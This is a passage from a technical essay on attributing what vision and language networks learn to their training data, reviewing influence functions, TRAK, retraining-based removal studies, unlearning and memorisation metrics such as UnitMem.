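A photograph of a spaniel on a lawn may strengthen a floppy-ear detector because of the ears or because of the lawn. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) try to show which part of a training image matters. They first score the training image's influence for a test image, then compute how the score would change with a small change to each pixel of the training image. They plot these rates as a heatmap. To reduce noise, they average the heatmap over about 50 copies of the training image with small random changes.

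Koh and Liang had already computed influence pixel by pixel, but to attack a network. They altered a single training photograph so slightly that its stored colours stayed the same when rounded, retrained the last layer of their dog-and-fish network, and checked one test photograph that the network had previously classified correctly. In 335 of 591 cases (57%), the network now got it wrong. The alterations barely changed the training photographs' pixels but greatly changed their activations in the last hidden layer. An image's influence on a class can therefore depend heavily on details that people can't see, which is a reason for caution about any heatmap that looks sensible.

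Bacha and George score a training image by the cosine of the angle between its loss gradient and the test image's. This score doesn't require a Hessian and ignores the length of the gradients. They also tried influence functions, but the top results were often atypical images with a high loss, which is a known weakness of gradient methods. The cosine selected images that looked like the test image. It is easier to understand than influence functions, but it doesn't estimate the size of an effect. A training image can get the top score even if the network already classifies it perfectly and training on it would hardly change the weights.

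The heatmaps depend on the test image. When a training photograph contained both a person and a dog, its heatmap highlighted the person for a test photograph of a person and the dog for a test photograph of a dog. In another experiment, Bacha and George put a red square in the corner of training photographs of sheep and trained a network to tell sheep from cows. The network then mistook a sheep without a square for a cow. A standard heatmap of the test photograph highlighted the sheep, which didn't explain the mistake, because the cause was the missing square. The most influential training photograph was a sheep with a square, and its heatmap highlighted the square.

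They also tested the heatmaps by masking pixels. They trained a small network on 90% of the CIFAR-10 training images and took pairs of one test image and one influential image from the remaining 10%. In each influential image, they kept only the highest-scoring pixels and replaced the rest with the average colour. They then trained the network on the masked image for one step and measured the loss on the test image. Keeping the highest-scoring 20% of pixels lowered the loss by 0.078 on average, while keeping a random 20% raised it by 0.083. The difference shrank as they kept more pixels, and at 70% it was no longer statistically significant.

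This shows that the highlighted pixels are more useful than random ones for one further step of training, but not that they mattered in the original training, which never used those images. Random pixels are also an easy baseline to beat, because scattered dots destroy the shape of an object. A heatmap that outlined the object in each training image, without using the test image, might also have beaten random pixels.

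Adapting the method to a detector looks simple. The gradient of the detector's activation would replace the gradient of the test loss, and the heatmap would then show which part of the spaniel photograph raises or lowers that activation. Bacha and George do something close to this when they compute heatmaps from a hidden layer of the training image instead of its pixels. The layer gives one map per channel, which they average into a single picture. Keeping the maps separate could have shown them which detectors were involved.

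### Why the estimates disagree with retraining

The derivation assumes that the loss has only one minimum, that training reached it, and that removing the image would change the network's parameters only slightly. None of these holds for most neural networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, reports that the original form of influence functions performs poorly in practice.

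Koh and Liang got good results with a small convolutional network of 2,616 weights. Its training had not fully converged, and its Hessian had negative eigenvalues that made the formula unusable, so they added a small constant to the diagonal, which is called damping. For the 100 most influential training images, the predicted and actual changes in the loss on a test image had a correlation of 0.86. They measured the actual changes by removing each image in turn and continuing training from the existing weights instead of starting again.

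Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, found that this success was limited. They first tested networks small enough that the Hessian could be computed exactly, trained on measurements of 150 iris flowers. The rank correlation between the estimates and the results of retraining was 0.97 with weight decay, but only 0.508 without it. Widening the hidden layer from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and the estimates were also worse for deeper networks. Their quality varied a lot between test points. On ImageNet, even the results of retraining could be noisy, which leaves nothing reliable to compare the estimates with.

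*Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) repeated the iris experiment 50 times and found no significant effect of width or depth. They suspect the earlier trend came from a lack of statistical testing. However, they too saw influence estimates become much less accurate in larger networks trained on images. They argue that the retraining check itself may be at fault. When they removed an image and continued training, an image network's test loss jumped around, which suggests that the network had moved to a different minimum. In that case, much of the measured change has little to do with the missing image.

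Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, give a fuller explanation. They divide the disagreement with retraining into five parts. Three of them come from comparing different things:

- Retraining usually starts from the initial weights, but the formula describes a small movement away from the finished ones.
- Damping keeps the weights close to where they were.
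- Continuing to train an unfinished network improves it on all the images, whether or not one is missing.

The remaining two are real errors, which come from treating the network as linear and from solving the equations approximately. The first three were much larger than these errors in nearly all the experiments.

Bae and colleagues then define the quantity that the formula does estimate, which they call the proximal Bregman response function. With the sign for extra weight instead of removal, the new weights minimise

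$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_j D_j(\theta, \hat\theta) + \epsilon L_i(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta - \hat\theta\rVert^2$$

where $\hat\theta$ now stands for the finished weights, whether or not they are at a minimum, and $D_j$ measures how far the prediction on training image $j$ has moved from the finished network's prediction. In words, one adjusts the finished network to do slightly better on image $i$ while keeping its other predictions and its weights nearly the same. The matching formula replaces the Hessian with $G + \lambda I$, where $G$ is a related matrix, called the Gauss-Newton matrix, that never has negative curvature. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) uses this version, and *Steering by Influence* (2026) points out that it gives the exact influence for the new quantity.

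Bae and colleagues removed randomly chosen training images from a tenth of the MNIST digits and compared the estimates with three kinds of actual result. The table gives the rank correlations for the change in test loss.

| Network | Retraining from the start | Retraining from the finished weights | The adjusted network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
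| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

The correlations with retraining from the start are all close to zero. Since each experiment removed only 20 images, they are rough, and a randomly chosen digit probably has very little effect to predict. Koh and Liang's test was easier because they used the most influential images. But the last column shows that the formula does estimate something fairly well.

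Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately estimate something other than the effect of full retraining, and that they are not fragile. This defence is reasonable if the goal is to find mislabelled images, where the effect of full retraining hardly matters. It is less reassuring if the goal is to learn where a detector came from. For the floppy-ear detector, the formula estimates how the detector's activation would change if we adjusted the finished network to do a little better or worse on one photograph, not whether training without that photograph would have produced a floppy-ear detector at all.

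The finished detector doesn't fire on the handbag, so a small adjustment for that image doesn't change the detector's own incoming weights. If the network also classifies the handbag with near certainty, the handbag's gradient is tiny throughout the network, and its influence on any detector is close to zero. An influence function would therefore miss the handbag's part in making the detector specific to ears.

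However, adjusting the finished network makes a detector easier to study, because it stays in the same channel and one can compare its activation before and after the adjustment. A network retrained from new starting weights may have its floppy-ear detectors in other channels, or may spread the detection across several.

The choice of test photograph is another source of instability. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017) shows that a small change to a test image can considerably alter its loss gradient and therefore the ranking of training images, especially when the input has many dimensions. The gradient of a detector's activation also depends on the test photograph, so lists for a detector could have the same problem. Comparing the lists for several similar photographs would be an easy way to check.

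### Sampling nearby networks instead of inverting the Hessian

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid the Hessian altogether. They take the finished network and continue training it with random noise added to each step and a pull back towards the finished weights. This produces many slightly different networks. In each one, they record the loss on training image $i$ and the quantity of interest $q$, and the influence is minus the covariance of the two:

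$$I_i(q) = -\mathrm{Cov}\big(L_i(\theta),\, q(\theta)\big).$$

If the floppy-ear detector tends to activate more strongly in networks that do better on a spaniel photograph, the covariance is negative and the photograph's influence is positive. Kreer and colleagues show that the classical formula, where it is valid, is the leading term of this one. The new formula also captures some effects of the loss surface's shape around the network that a single Hessian misses, and it does not require the network to be at a minimum.

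They tested it by retraining a small image classifier on many random subsets of CIFAR-10 and checking how well each method predicted the resulting losses. The Bayesian version performed about as well as EK-FAC, a leading layer-by-layer approximation of the Hessian. It was slightly better on smaller datasets and slightly worse on larger ones, but the differences were within the margin of error. Both beat TRAK, another gradient-based method, and a plain comparison of gradients. This is stronger evidence than the single-image tests, because removing a large part of the data has an effect big enough to distinguish from training noise. The test also shows that influence estimates can predict some results of real retraining, despite the near-zero correlations for single digits.

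EK-FAC was about five times faster than the Bayesian version in these image experiments. The Bayesian version is faster on large models, by about a hundred times on the largest language models timed.

Kreer and colleagues also ran both methods on Inception-v1 (GoogLeNet). For a photograph of a terrier, both methods picked out other terriers, and for several photographs they chose some of the same training images. The target was again the loss on the test photograph, but the formula works for any quantity that can be recorded in each sampled network. The same run could therefore have saved the activations of the floppy-ear detectors in mixed4d and their contributions to "Labrador retriever". Computing the contributions afresh in each sampled network would avoid the awkward step of working out how a training image changes a gradient.

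The main difficulty is sampling properly around a large network. Kreer and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard, and that nobody yet has a rigorous way to choose the amount of noise or the strength of the pull. Both settings are part of the definition of the influence being measured. On CIFAR-10, the scores for losses were stable over a wide range of settings, but scores for a single detector could be more sensitive. With a weak pull, some of the sampled networks might use the detector's channel for a different pattern, and the covariance would then mix the influence on two detectors.

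## Removing training images and retraining

Retraining a network without a training image measures the effect of removing that image, which influence functions only estimate. If a floppy-ear detector fires less strongly in networks trained without a certain spaniel photograph, by more than chance would produce, the photograph had a counterfactual influence on the detector. The test needs no assumptions about minima or small changes to the weights.

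### Noise and cost

Chance differences between training runs can be larger than the effect of removing images. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) trained ResNet-9 classifiers on random subsets of CIFAR-10, several times per subset (*Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*). For a typical test image, differences between runs on the same subset added 3.43 times as much variance to the network's output as the choice of subset did. On two language tasks, the ratios were 0.19 and 0.39.

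This noise makes attribution methods look worse than they are when researchers check them against retraining. If $\lambda$ is the ratio and $R$ is the number of networks trained on each subset, then

$$\text{measured correlation} = \frac{\text{true correlation}}{\sqrt{1 + \lambda / R}}.$$

With a ratio of 3.43, a perfect method would have a measured correlation of 0.48 with one network per subset, 0.77 with five and 0.92 with twenty. Vary and colleagues estimate the noise from as few as two networks per subset and correct for it. This let them reproduce the usual five-network result with two to five times fewer training runs.

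A single image is much harder to test than a subset. Suppose, for illustration, that all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images had effects of the same size, some positive and some negative, and that each subset contained half of them. The noise in one training run would then be about 200 times as large as the effect of one image. Giving both networks the same starting weights and order of images can reduce the noise. *LoRIF* did this with a small language model, but still averaged over 50 seeds. Testing 50 training examples took 2,550 training runs, on a training set of only 1,024 text sequences.

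Another approach is to train networks on many random subsets of the training images and fit a linear regression that predicts a network's output based on which images it was trained on. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) calls this an "oracle" for attribution, but notes that an accurate fit may take tens or hundreds of thousands of trained networks.

A retrained network may have its floppy-ear detector in a different channel, so the researcher also has to find it again by searching for a channel that responds to floppy ears or by fitting a new probe. Either method could succeed even if the detector has changed considerably.

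### How TRAK ranks images

Because retraining takes so much computation, researchers usually rank the training images with a method that needs less, then remove the highest-ranked images. Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) did this for two visual concepts in *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, using TRAK to rank the images.

TRAK starts from logistic regression, a simple classifier. Statisticians already had a good way to approximate the effect of removing one example from its training data. They take one step of Newton's method, which jumps to the point where the loss would be lowest if its curvature were constant. To use this approximation on a neural network, Park and colleagues replace the network with a linear approximation around its trained weights. The gradient of the network's output on an image then serves as the input to the logistic regression.

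These gradients have one number per weight, which is millions for a typical classifier. TRAK multiplies them by a random matrix to get much shorter lists that roughly preserve the similarities between images. Write $g_i$ for the shortened gradient of training image $i$, $g_t$ for that of the test image, and $p_i$ for the probability that the network gives to the training image's correct label. Apart from a denominator that is usually close to 1, the score is

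$$\tau_i(t) = g_t^{\top} \, (G^{\top} R \, G)^{-1} \, g_i \, (1 - p_i)$$

where $G$ stacks the shortened gradients of all the training images and $R$ weights each image by $p_i(1-p_i)$. The last factor is large when the network is unsure of the training image's label, as in the representer formula. The middle factor does the job of the inverse Hessian and accounts for the resistance of the other training images. Finally, TRAK combines the results from several independently trained networks, since the scores from any one network are noisy.

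Park and colleagues tested the scores by summing them over the images in each random subset and comparing the sums with the outputs of networks trained on those subsets. On CIFAR-10, TRAK could match the regression approach while running 100 to 1,000 times faster.

### Removing the images behind a concept

Konz and colleagues trained 20 ResNet-18 classifiers, each from a different seed, on a random tenth of ImageNet (about 128,000 images). The networks were about 45% accurate. For each concept, the researchers fitted a probe to the activations of a hidden layer.

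The probe for the first concept, snakes, had 4,374 training images, half of them from ImageNet's 17 snake classes, and 170 validation images. The second concept was a transition from a finely detailed region to a smooth one, such as fur against a plain wall. Some units in GoogLeNet detect such transitions, so Konz and colleagues collected the ImageNet images that activated those units most. This gave only 362 training images and 20 validation images.

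They then treated the network's early layers and the probe as a single classifier and used TRAK to score each of the 128,000 images for its effect on the classifier's answers. For the snake concept, the top images showed whole snakes when the probe was applied to deeper layers, but mostly snake-like textures when it was applied to an early one. The top images for the other concept included pomegranate seeds on a flat background and the stitching on a baseball.

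Konz and colleagues deleted the top 100, 1,000 or 10,000 images, retrained the networks, and fitted new probes to the layer where both concepts had been easiest to detect on average. Probe accuracy did not change for either concept, even though the largest deletion removed almost 8% of the training set. They also tried probes with only a few non-zero weights. A probe with a single non-zero weight depends on one hidden unit, so it comes closest to testing a single detector. These sparse probes were less accurate to begin with, but removing images did not make them worse.

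Konz and colleagues conclude that concept learning is spread across many training images, with no small set critical to it. This may well be true, but their evidence is weaker than it looks.

One problem is that they left the probe's own training images unchanged. The network's training set contained about 2,190 snake photographs, and they don't report how many were among the 10,000 deleted images. Even if all of them were, the new probe could still learn from every snake photograph in its own training set. It only needed a combination of the network's activations that separates snakes from other things, and activations for scales, curves and patterned skin might have been enough. The test therefore shows that a probe could still recognise snakes from the activations, but not that the network still had its own snake detector or that any such detector was as strong as before.

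The result for edges is also imprecise. With 20 validation images, accuracy can only change in steps of 5 percentage points. A probe that classified 18 of them correctly could have a true accuracy from roughly 68% to 99%. Konz and colleagues report that probes on the same network got identical scores at every level of removal, and attribute this to the small validation set.

The ranking may not have identified the most influential images either. TRAK assumes that the network was trained on the same labels that appear in the formula. The ResNets were trained on ImageNet's class labels, but Konz and colleagues put the labels "snake" and "not snake" in the formula, which they got by running one of their probes on the training images. The scores therefore describe a hypothetical network trained to recognise the concept. Konz and colleagues also averaged the scores over the whole ImageNet validation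 sample, where fewer than 2% of images show snakes. If the ranking was poor, they removed roughly a random 8% of the data, which would probably have little effect.

Other images may also have made up for those removed. A classifier that loses its best photographs of pythons can still learn about long curved shapes from ropes, lizards and hoses. Konz and colleagues note that most training images might be useful for learning about edges. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) describes a related experiment on classifiers that first score named concepts and then compute their answer from those scores. One relied on "bookcase" as a sign of being indoors. After the experimenters removed that concept and retrained the model in the ordinary way, it relied on "bedroom" instead. But in a collection of celebrity photographs, ordinary retraining was enough to stop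 a model from using the sex of a face to predict hair colour.

Replacement would support the claim that no small set of images is necessary, but it would not mean that each image contributed equally to the original detector. It also may not occur for every output. In *STRIDE* (2026), the influence on a single prediction of a vision model was concentrated in a few training images, and removing the top-ranked ones lowered that prediction's probability. Individual predictions could change in this way even if accuracy over a whole set of photographs stayed the same.

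### Removing one gorilla at a time

Nolting and colleagues measured both constituting shares and counterfactual influence for the same probe, so the two can be compared. Their collection has 45,232 photographs of 132 gorillas. They trained the probe for sex on photographs of 46 adults: 31 females, 10 silverbacks (mature males) and 5 blackbacks (maturing males). On gorillas that neither the probe nor the network had been trained on, it reached an AUROC of 0.91, meaning that a randomly chosen photograph of a male scored higher than a randomly chosen photograph of a female 91% of the time.

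Blackbacks were over-represented by a factor of four among the photographs that accounted for 90% of the probe, but leaving out any one gorilla changed the AUROC by at most 0.016.

The two results are compatible. A typical silverback is easy to classify, so the probe's error on it and its share of the weights are both close to zero. Blackbacks look more like females, so the probe makes larger errors on them and they get larger shares. But when one blackback is removed, training on the remaining photographs can still produce much the same direction. One randomly chosen photograph of each of the 46 adults was enough to train a probe that separated the sexes well.

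Some of the gap also comes from using AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose a probe gives two males scores of 3 and 1 and two females scores of 0 and −2, and that removing a gorilla changes these to 2.1, 0.4, 0.3 and −1. The lower male score is now only 0.1 above the higher female score, down from 1, but the AUROC is still 1. A large change in the probe's weights could therefore barely change the AUROC. Comparing the weights before and after each removal would be a fairer test of how far an image's share differs from its influence.

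The shares were still somewhat informative, as the gorillas with the largest shares of a weight also tended to have the largest effects when removed. Removing some of these gorillas improved the probe, perhaps because fitting an ambiguous blackback moves the boundary to a place that suits only that animal.

Varying the strength of the penalty on large weights also changed the probe's constituting images, but it changed the AUROC by only 0.008 on average in the second half of the network. Two probes can therefore separate the sexes almost equally well and have different lists of constituting images, so neither list is strong evidence of where the network's ability came from.

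Removing one animal is a mild test because four of the five blackbacks always remained. Removing all five would show whether the probe needs blackbacks as a group. More importantly, Nolting and colleagues refitted only the probe, not the network. They did show that the network uses the direction. When they pushed the activations towards the opposite sex, 24% of photographs that had matched a gorilla of the same sex now matched one of the opposite sex, compared with less than 4% for random directions. But to find the photographs that gave the network this direction, they would have had to retrain the network, and probably the general-purpose model it was built from.

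### A network trained without faces

In *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) retrained a whole network after removing images with faces from its training data. They wanted to know whether brains need experience of faces to develop regions that specialise in them. They used face-detection software and two human raters to search ImageNet's 1.28 million training images for faces of people, other primates, cartoon characters and dolls. They removed every image that either rater had flagged, then dropped any category with fewer than 640 images left. They trained AlexNet, an early convolutional classifier, on the remaining 662,619 images in 736 categories.

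They then looked for face-selective channels among the 256 in the last convolutional layer. A channel qualified if its average activation was significantly higher for faces than for whichever of 204 kinds of object activated it most. Two channels qualified, compared with four in a normally trained AlexNet.

| Measure | Normal AlexNet | Trained without faces |
|---|---|---|
| Face-selective channels | 4 | 2 |
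| Activation on faces divided by activation on the next category | 3.63 | 1.29 |
| Stronger response to upright faces than to inverted ones | Yes | No |
| Faces correctly classified as faces | 93.9% | 86.5% |
| Accuracy at telling 133 people apart | 65.9% | 69.3% |

The last two rows come from new classifiers that Xu and colleagues trained on photographs of faces, using the activations as input. Like the snake probe, they show what someone can read from the activations. The first three rows are better evidence about detectors, because they describe the channels themselves. Without faces in the training set, the channels still responded more strongly to faces, but only slightly. They also responded over a larger area of each photograph, and the network represented faces more like ordinary objects.

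Xu and colleagues trained five more networks without faces and found one or two weakly face-selective channels in each. They suggest that networks can combine features learned from other objects into a rough response to faces. The same kind of replacement may have occurred in the snake experiment, where the removal was much less thorough. If the same holds for dogs, a classifier trained without any images of floppy ears might still have a channel that responds slightly more to floppy ears than to anything else.

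It is less clear how much of the loss of selectivity came from the missing faces. The deprived network was trained on about half as many images as the normal one and 264 fewer categories, and either difference could have made its detectors less specific. A better comparison would be a network trained on the same number of images from the same categories as the deprived network, with faces left in. Xu and colleagues also compared their deprived networks with only one normal AlexNet, so the difference between two and four channels could be partly due to chance.

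One or two channels is also not many. With 256 channels and 205 categories, about one channel would have faces as its top category if top categories were random. Requiring a significant lead makes such chance results less likely, and the channels also preferred faces in a second set of pictures. Still, a detector this weak may not have come from training.

Baek, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, found face-selective units in AlexNets with random weights. They counted each position in each channel as a separate unit. In the last convolutional layer, an average of 250 of the 43,264 units responded significantly more to faces than to other objects. These units responded less to faces whose parts had been scrambled, so they were not just detecting an eye or a patch of skin. Baek and colleagues also found units selective for other objects. The face-selective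 units were spread over many channels, so they are not the same as the face-selective channels in Xu and colleagues' study. But they suggest that some of what remains after a removal was there before training. A removal study therefore needs an untrained network as a baseline. If a detector is no weaker after the removal than in the untrained network, there may be no source images to find.

### Removing text that delays a detector

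In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) found that removing selected training data had a clear effect on language models. They looked for the training text that gives rise to induction heads, which are parts of a language model that continue repeated patterns. If "A B" has appeared earlier in a text and "A" appears again, an induction head raises the probability of "B".

Their score is an influence function whose target is how strongly the head favours the correct continuation in random repeated sequences. They take gradients only with respect to that head's weights, so the score omits any text that shaped the head indirectly through earlier parts of the model. The dual form similarly omits the images that shaped a detector's inputs.

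Chen and colleagues trained four small Pythia models, with 14 to 160 million weights, and scored all the text used around the time the induction heads appeared, which was about a million samples for the smallest model. They then repeated the training with the same seed and data order, but ignored or duplicated up to about 10% of the samples. Ignoring the top-scoring samples delayed or weakened the induction head, and duplicating them made it appear sooner. Ignoring or duplicating random samples had almost no effect. The experiments took about 800 hours on A100 processors.

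Many of the top samples contained repetitive text, such as XML, LaTeX code or meaningless strings of repeated letters. Samples chosen for one induction head also affected the others, which suggests that these samples matter for the pattern the heads detect rather than for one head. A similar test in an image classifier could check whether the training images chosen for one floppy-ear channel also strengthen the others.

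By contrast, Konz and colleagues removed a similar fraction of the data and saw no change. The most likely explanation is that the two groups measured at different times. Chen and colleagues tracked the heads during training, and they report that models with and without the top samples eventually reached similar scores. Even when they ignored 95% of the samples during the critical period, the induction head continued to develop. Konz and colleagues examined only finished networks, after 176 passes through the data, so their experiment could not have detected whether removing snake photographs delayed the snake concept.

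The difference could have other causes. Chen and colleagues measured a specific head's behaviour, whereas Konz and colleagues fitted a new probe that could compensate for a change in the network. Chen and colleagues also calculated influence from the model's real training loss, so their ranking was probably better. Induction heads appear suddenly, so even a small delay is easy to see, whereas a concept that develops gradually might show no jump. Saving copies of the image classifiers during training and testing the same channel in each copy would help distinguish these explanations.

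Neither study measured what a detector contributes to an output. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) come closer, using a language model. They estimate how each training example changes the weights that link internal features to refusals, and they found that retraining without examples that mainly affect the wrong features raises accuracy by up to 4.5 percentage points. For an image classifier, one could remove the beagle images, retrain, and compare how much the floppy-ear detectors contribute to "Labrador retriever" before and after.

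### Detectors that appear after a removal

These experiments all test whether removing images weakens a detector. In *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?*, Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026) show that removing images can also create a detector. They study machine unlearning, which is meant to remove the effect of some training data without retraining, and they judge its success by comparison with retrained networks.

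Their main experiment used small vision transformers trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes that form 20 groups. They trained 20 networks on the full data and 20 without one class from each group, which removed 20% of the images. Channels don't correspond across networks, so they took the directions along which each network's activations varied most and recorded how strongly every image in a shared set activated each direction. They counted directions from different networks as the same feature if the images activated them similarly.

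Some features disappeared after the removal, and others occurred only in the retrained networks. The two kinds of change were about equally large. The same pattern appeared with another architecture, another dataset and smaller removals.

The overall change may be small, however. Using photographs of flowers from a different dataset, Dolgova and colleagues measured how much of the retrained networks' features was missing from the original networks, on a scale from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). The result was 0.049, and differences between random seeds could account for part of that. Classifiers built on the two sets of networks identified the flowers with almost the same accuracy, 89.7% and 90.3%. These results fit the finding of Konz and colleagues that much of what a network learns remains after a large removal of training images. Accuracy is a limited test of the effects of removal, because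 a network can gain or lose features while its accuracy hardly changes.

Dolgova and colleagues also proved that removing a tiny fraction of the data can have a large effect in a specially constructed case. Let each example have a label $y$ of +1 or −1 and two kinds of input. One is a shortcut that always agrees with the label. The other is a pair of numbers, $z_1$ and $z_2$, each +1 or −1 before scaling. In most examples, their product equals the label. In a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of examples, the product is the opposite of the label. The pair is multiplied by $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ in the common examples and by $\sqrt{1-\varepsilon}$ in the rare ones, so the average agreement between product and label is

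$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\varepsilon - \varepsilon\,(1-\varepsilon) = 0.$$

A network trained on all the examples therefore relies on the shortcut and never learns to detect the product. Deleting the rare examples makes the product a reliable sign of the label, so a retrained network learns to detect it, and after enough training this detector becomes much stronger than the shortcut. The fraction $\varepsilon$ can be arbitrarily small, but the rare examples then need much larger values of the pair than the common ones, about ten times as large when $\varepsilon$ is 1%.

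In this example, the rare data prevented a detector from forming. The handbag had a similar but milder effect when it stopped the floppy-ear detector from responding to brown leather. No analysis of the original network could trace the missing detector to the images that prevented it, because that network would have no such detector to analyse.

The comparison with unlearning is also a check on influence functions. One of the eight unlearning methods that Dolgova and colleagues tested uses an influence function to calculate how the weights should change when images are removed. The resulting networks stayed very close to the original ones, with a score of 0.050 on the flower photographs. The method changed the weights but did not produce the features that retraining produced. The other seven methods moved the networks further from the originals, but none closely recovered the retrained features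 either.

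## Units that respond to one memorised training image

Deleting thousands of highly ranked images left broad concepts such as snakes intact, perhaps because many other photographs could teach a network the same thing. An unusual photograph is harder to replace. If a network can classify it correctly only by memorising it, a few units might end up responding to that photograph alone, and their source would be easy to guess.

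### What counts as memorised

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, define memorisation by how much better a network does on an image when that image was in its training set. For training image $i$, the score is

$$\text{mem}(i) = \Pr[\text{correct on } i \mid \text{trained with } i] - \Pr[\text{correct on } i \mid \text{trained without } i]$$

where the probabilities are over the randomness of training. Suppose that networks label an ordinary Labrador photograph correctly 98% of the time if they trained on it and 97% of the time if they did not. Its score is 0.01, because other Labradors were enough to learn the label from. For a Labrador in a lobster costume, the figures might be 95% and 15%, which gives a score of 0.80. A mislabelled image scores high for the same reason, since nothing else in the training set supports its label.

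Feldman and Zhang trained thousands of networks on random 70% subsets of the data to avoid retraining for every image. They then compared the networks trained on a given image with those trained without it. About 32% of ImageNet's training images had memorisation scores of at least 0.3. Images with scores near 1 were unusual, ambiguous or mislabelled.

Their explanation is that datasets have a long tail of rare kinds of picture, some of which occur only once. A network in training cannot distinguish a rare but genuine example from a mistake, so one that does well on rare kinds will memorise both. As evidence, they found 1,462 ImageNet test photographs (2.9%) on which a memorised training image of the same class raised accuracy by at least 15 percentage points. For 1,298 of these, only one training image had this effect. *Generalization in Neural Networks Through the Lens of Magnitude Potential*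 (2026) picked out the 32 training images whose logits fitted worst with the rest of their class, and nearly all had a memorisation score of 1.00.

Feldman and Zhang also tested whether memorisation happens in the last layer. They trained a ResNet-50 on all of CIFAR-100, froze its detectors, and retrained only the last layer on random subsets. This left 38 images with memorisation scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained whole networks. The frozen detectors had already been trained on every image, and they apparently represented the unusual ones much like others of their class. Most memorisation therefore happens in the hidden layers, so a method that only divides up the last layer's weights would miss it.

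### Scoring a single unit

Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Memorization in SSL Vision Encoders*, introduced a score called UnitMem to look for memorisation in individual units. To compute it for one unit:

1. Take a training image and make ten altered copies, using the same random crops, flips and colour changes as in training.
2. Average the unit's activation over the copies and, for a channel, over the grid.
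3. Repeat this for every image in a sample of the training set.
4. Compare the largest of these averages, $\mu_{\max}$, with the mean of all the others, $\mu_{\text{rest}}$.

The score is

$$\text{UnitMem} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}.$$

It is 0 if every image activates the unit equally and 1 if only one image activates it at all.

Suppose a general floppy-ear detector and a unit tied to the lobster-costume photograph both have an activation of 6 on that photograph. On photographs of other floppy-eared dogs, the detector's activation is always 5, while the costume unit's averages 0.25. Both units have an activation of 0 on all other images.

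| Unit | Sample of images | Largest | Mean of the rest | UnitMem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floppy-ear detector | 50 floppy-eared dogs | 6 | 5 | 0.09 |
| Costume unit | 50 floppy-eared dogs | 6 | 0.25 | 0.92 |
| Floppy-ear detector | The same dogs and 950 other photographs | 6 | 0.25 | 0.92 |
| Costume unit | The same dogs and 950 other photographs | 6 | 0.01 | above 0.99 |

The score separates the two units well when every photograph shows a floppy-eared dog. In the mixed sample, however, the ordinary detector also scores 0.92, because most photographs contain no floppy ears. A high score can therefore mean that a unit responds to one image or to an uncommon pattern.

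Wang and colleagues tested for a version of this problem using wheels. They computed scores on 1,000 photographs from all ten classes of the STL10 dataset, about 30% of which showed wheels, and then on 1,000 photographs of cars. If the high-scoring units were wheel detectors, their scores should have fallen sharply on the cars. In the last layer, the highest score fell only from 0.905 to 0.870, and the average from 0.409 to 0.397. This rules out wheels as the main explanation, but a detector for taxi signs or open roofs would still score high among cars.

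### Scores by layer and training method

Most of these networks were self-supervised, meaning they learned without labels. SimCLR, one such method, trains a network to produce similar outputs for two altered copies of the same photograph and different outputs for other photographs. This rewards the network for telling individual images apart. Wang and colleagues used four self-supervised methods, ResNets of several sizes, and two vision transformers on five datasets ranging from house numbers to ImageNet.

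Every layer had high-scoring units. In the network from the wheel test, the highest score in the first layer was already 0.845, and the average rose only from 0.366 in that layer to 0.409 in the eighth. A score near 0.4 means that the top image activates the unit only about 2.3 times as strongly as the other images do on average, while a score of 0.905 means 20 times as strongly. Stronger image alterations during training and stronger weight decay both lowered the scores.

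UnitMem is adapted from class selectivity, which *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) used to measure whether a unit responds more to one class than to others. Class selectivity has the same formula but compares average activations for whole classes of test images. A unit that fires equally on all images of Labradors and on nothing else has a class selectivity of 1. The 2018 paper warns that class selectivity can miss useful units, because a unit with a little information about every class would score low.

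Wang and colleagues computed a class score of this kind on training images and compared it with UnitMem in two ResNet-9 networks trained on CIFAR-100. In the self-supervised network, most units in every layer had a higher UnitMem than class score. In the network trained with labels, most units in the later layers had a higher class score than UnitMem. They conclude that units in self-supervised networks memorise images, while late units in classifiers memorise classes.

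The second half of this result is puzzling because the strongest single image must activate a unit at least as much as the average image of any class does. With 100 classes of equal size and no negative activations, a class score can therefore exceed UnitMem by only about 2%. For example, a unit that fires equally on all 100 sampled images of one class and on nothing else would have a class score of 1 and a UnitMem of 0.98. Using altered copies to compute UnitMem does not seem to explain the gap, because Wang and colleagues found that the copies raise UnitMem. The comparison probably involved some step that the published formulas leave out.

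A later experiment fits the formulas better. Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues (2025), in *Captured by Captions*, compared three vision transformers trained on the same photographs: one with labels, one self-supervised, and one trained to match images to captions. In the late layers, the model trained with labels had the highest UnitMem. They interpret this as memorisation of individual images, but units that respond to whole classes would produce the same result.

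### Whether the image created the unit

A unit that fires on only one training image did not necessarily form because of that image. The network might have learned it from photographs of seafood as a detector for lobster claws, which also happens to respond strongly to the costume. Several of Wang and colleagues' experiments are relevant to this question.

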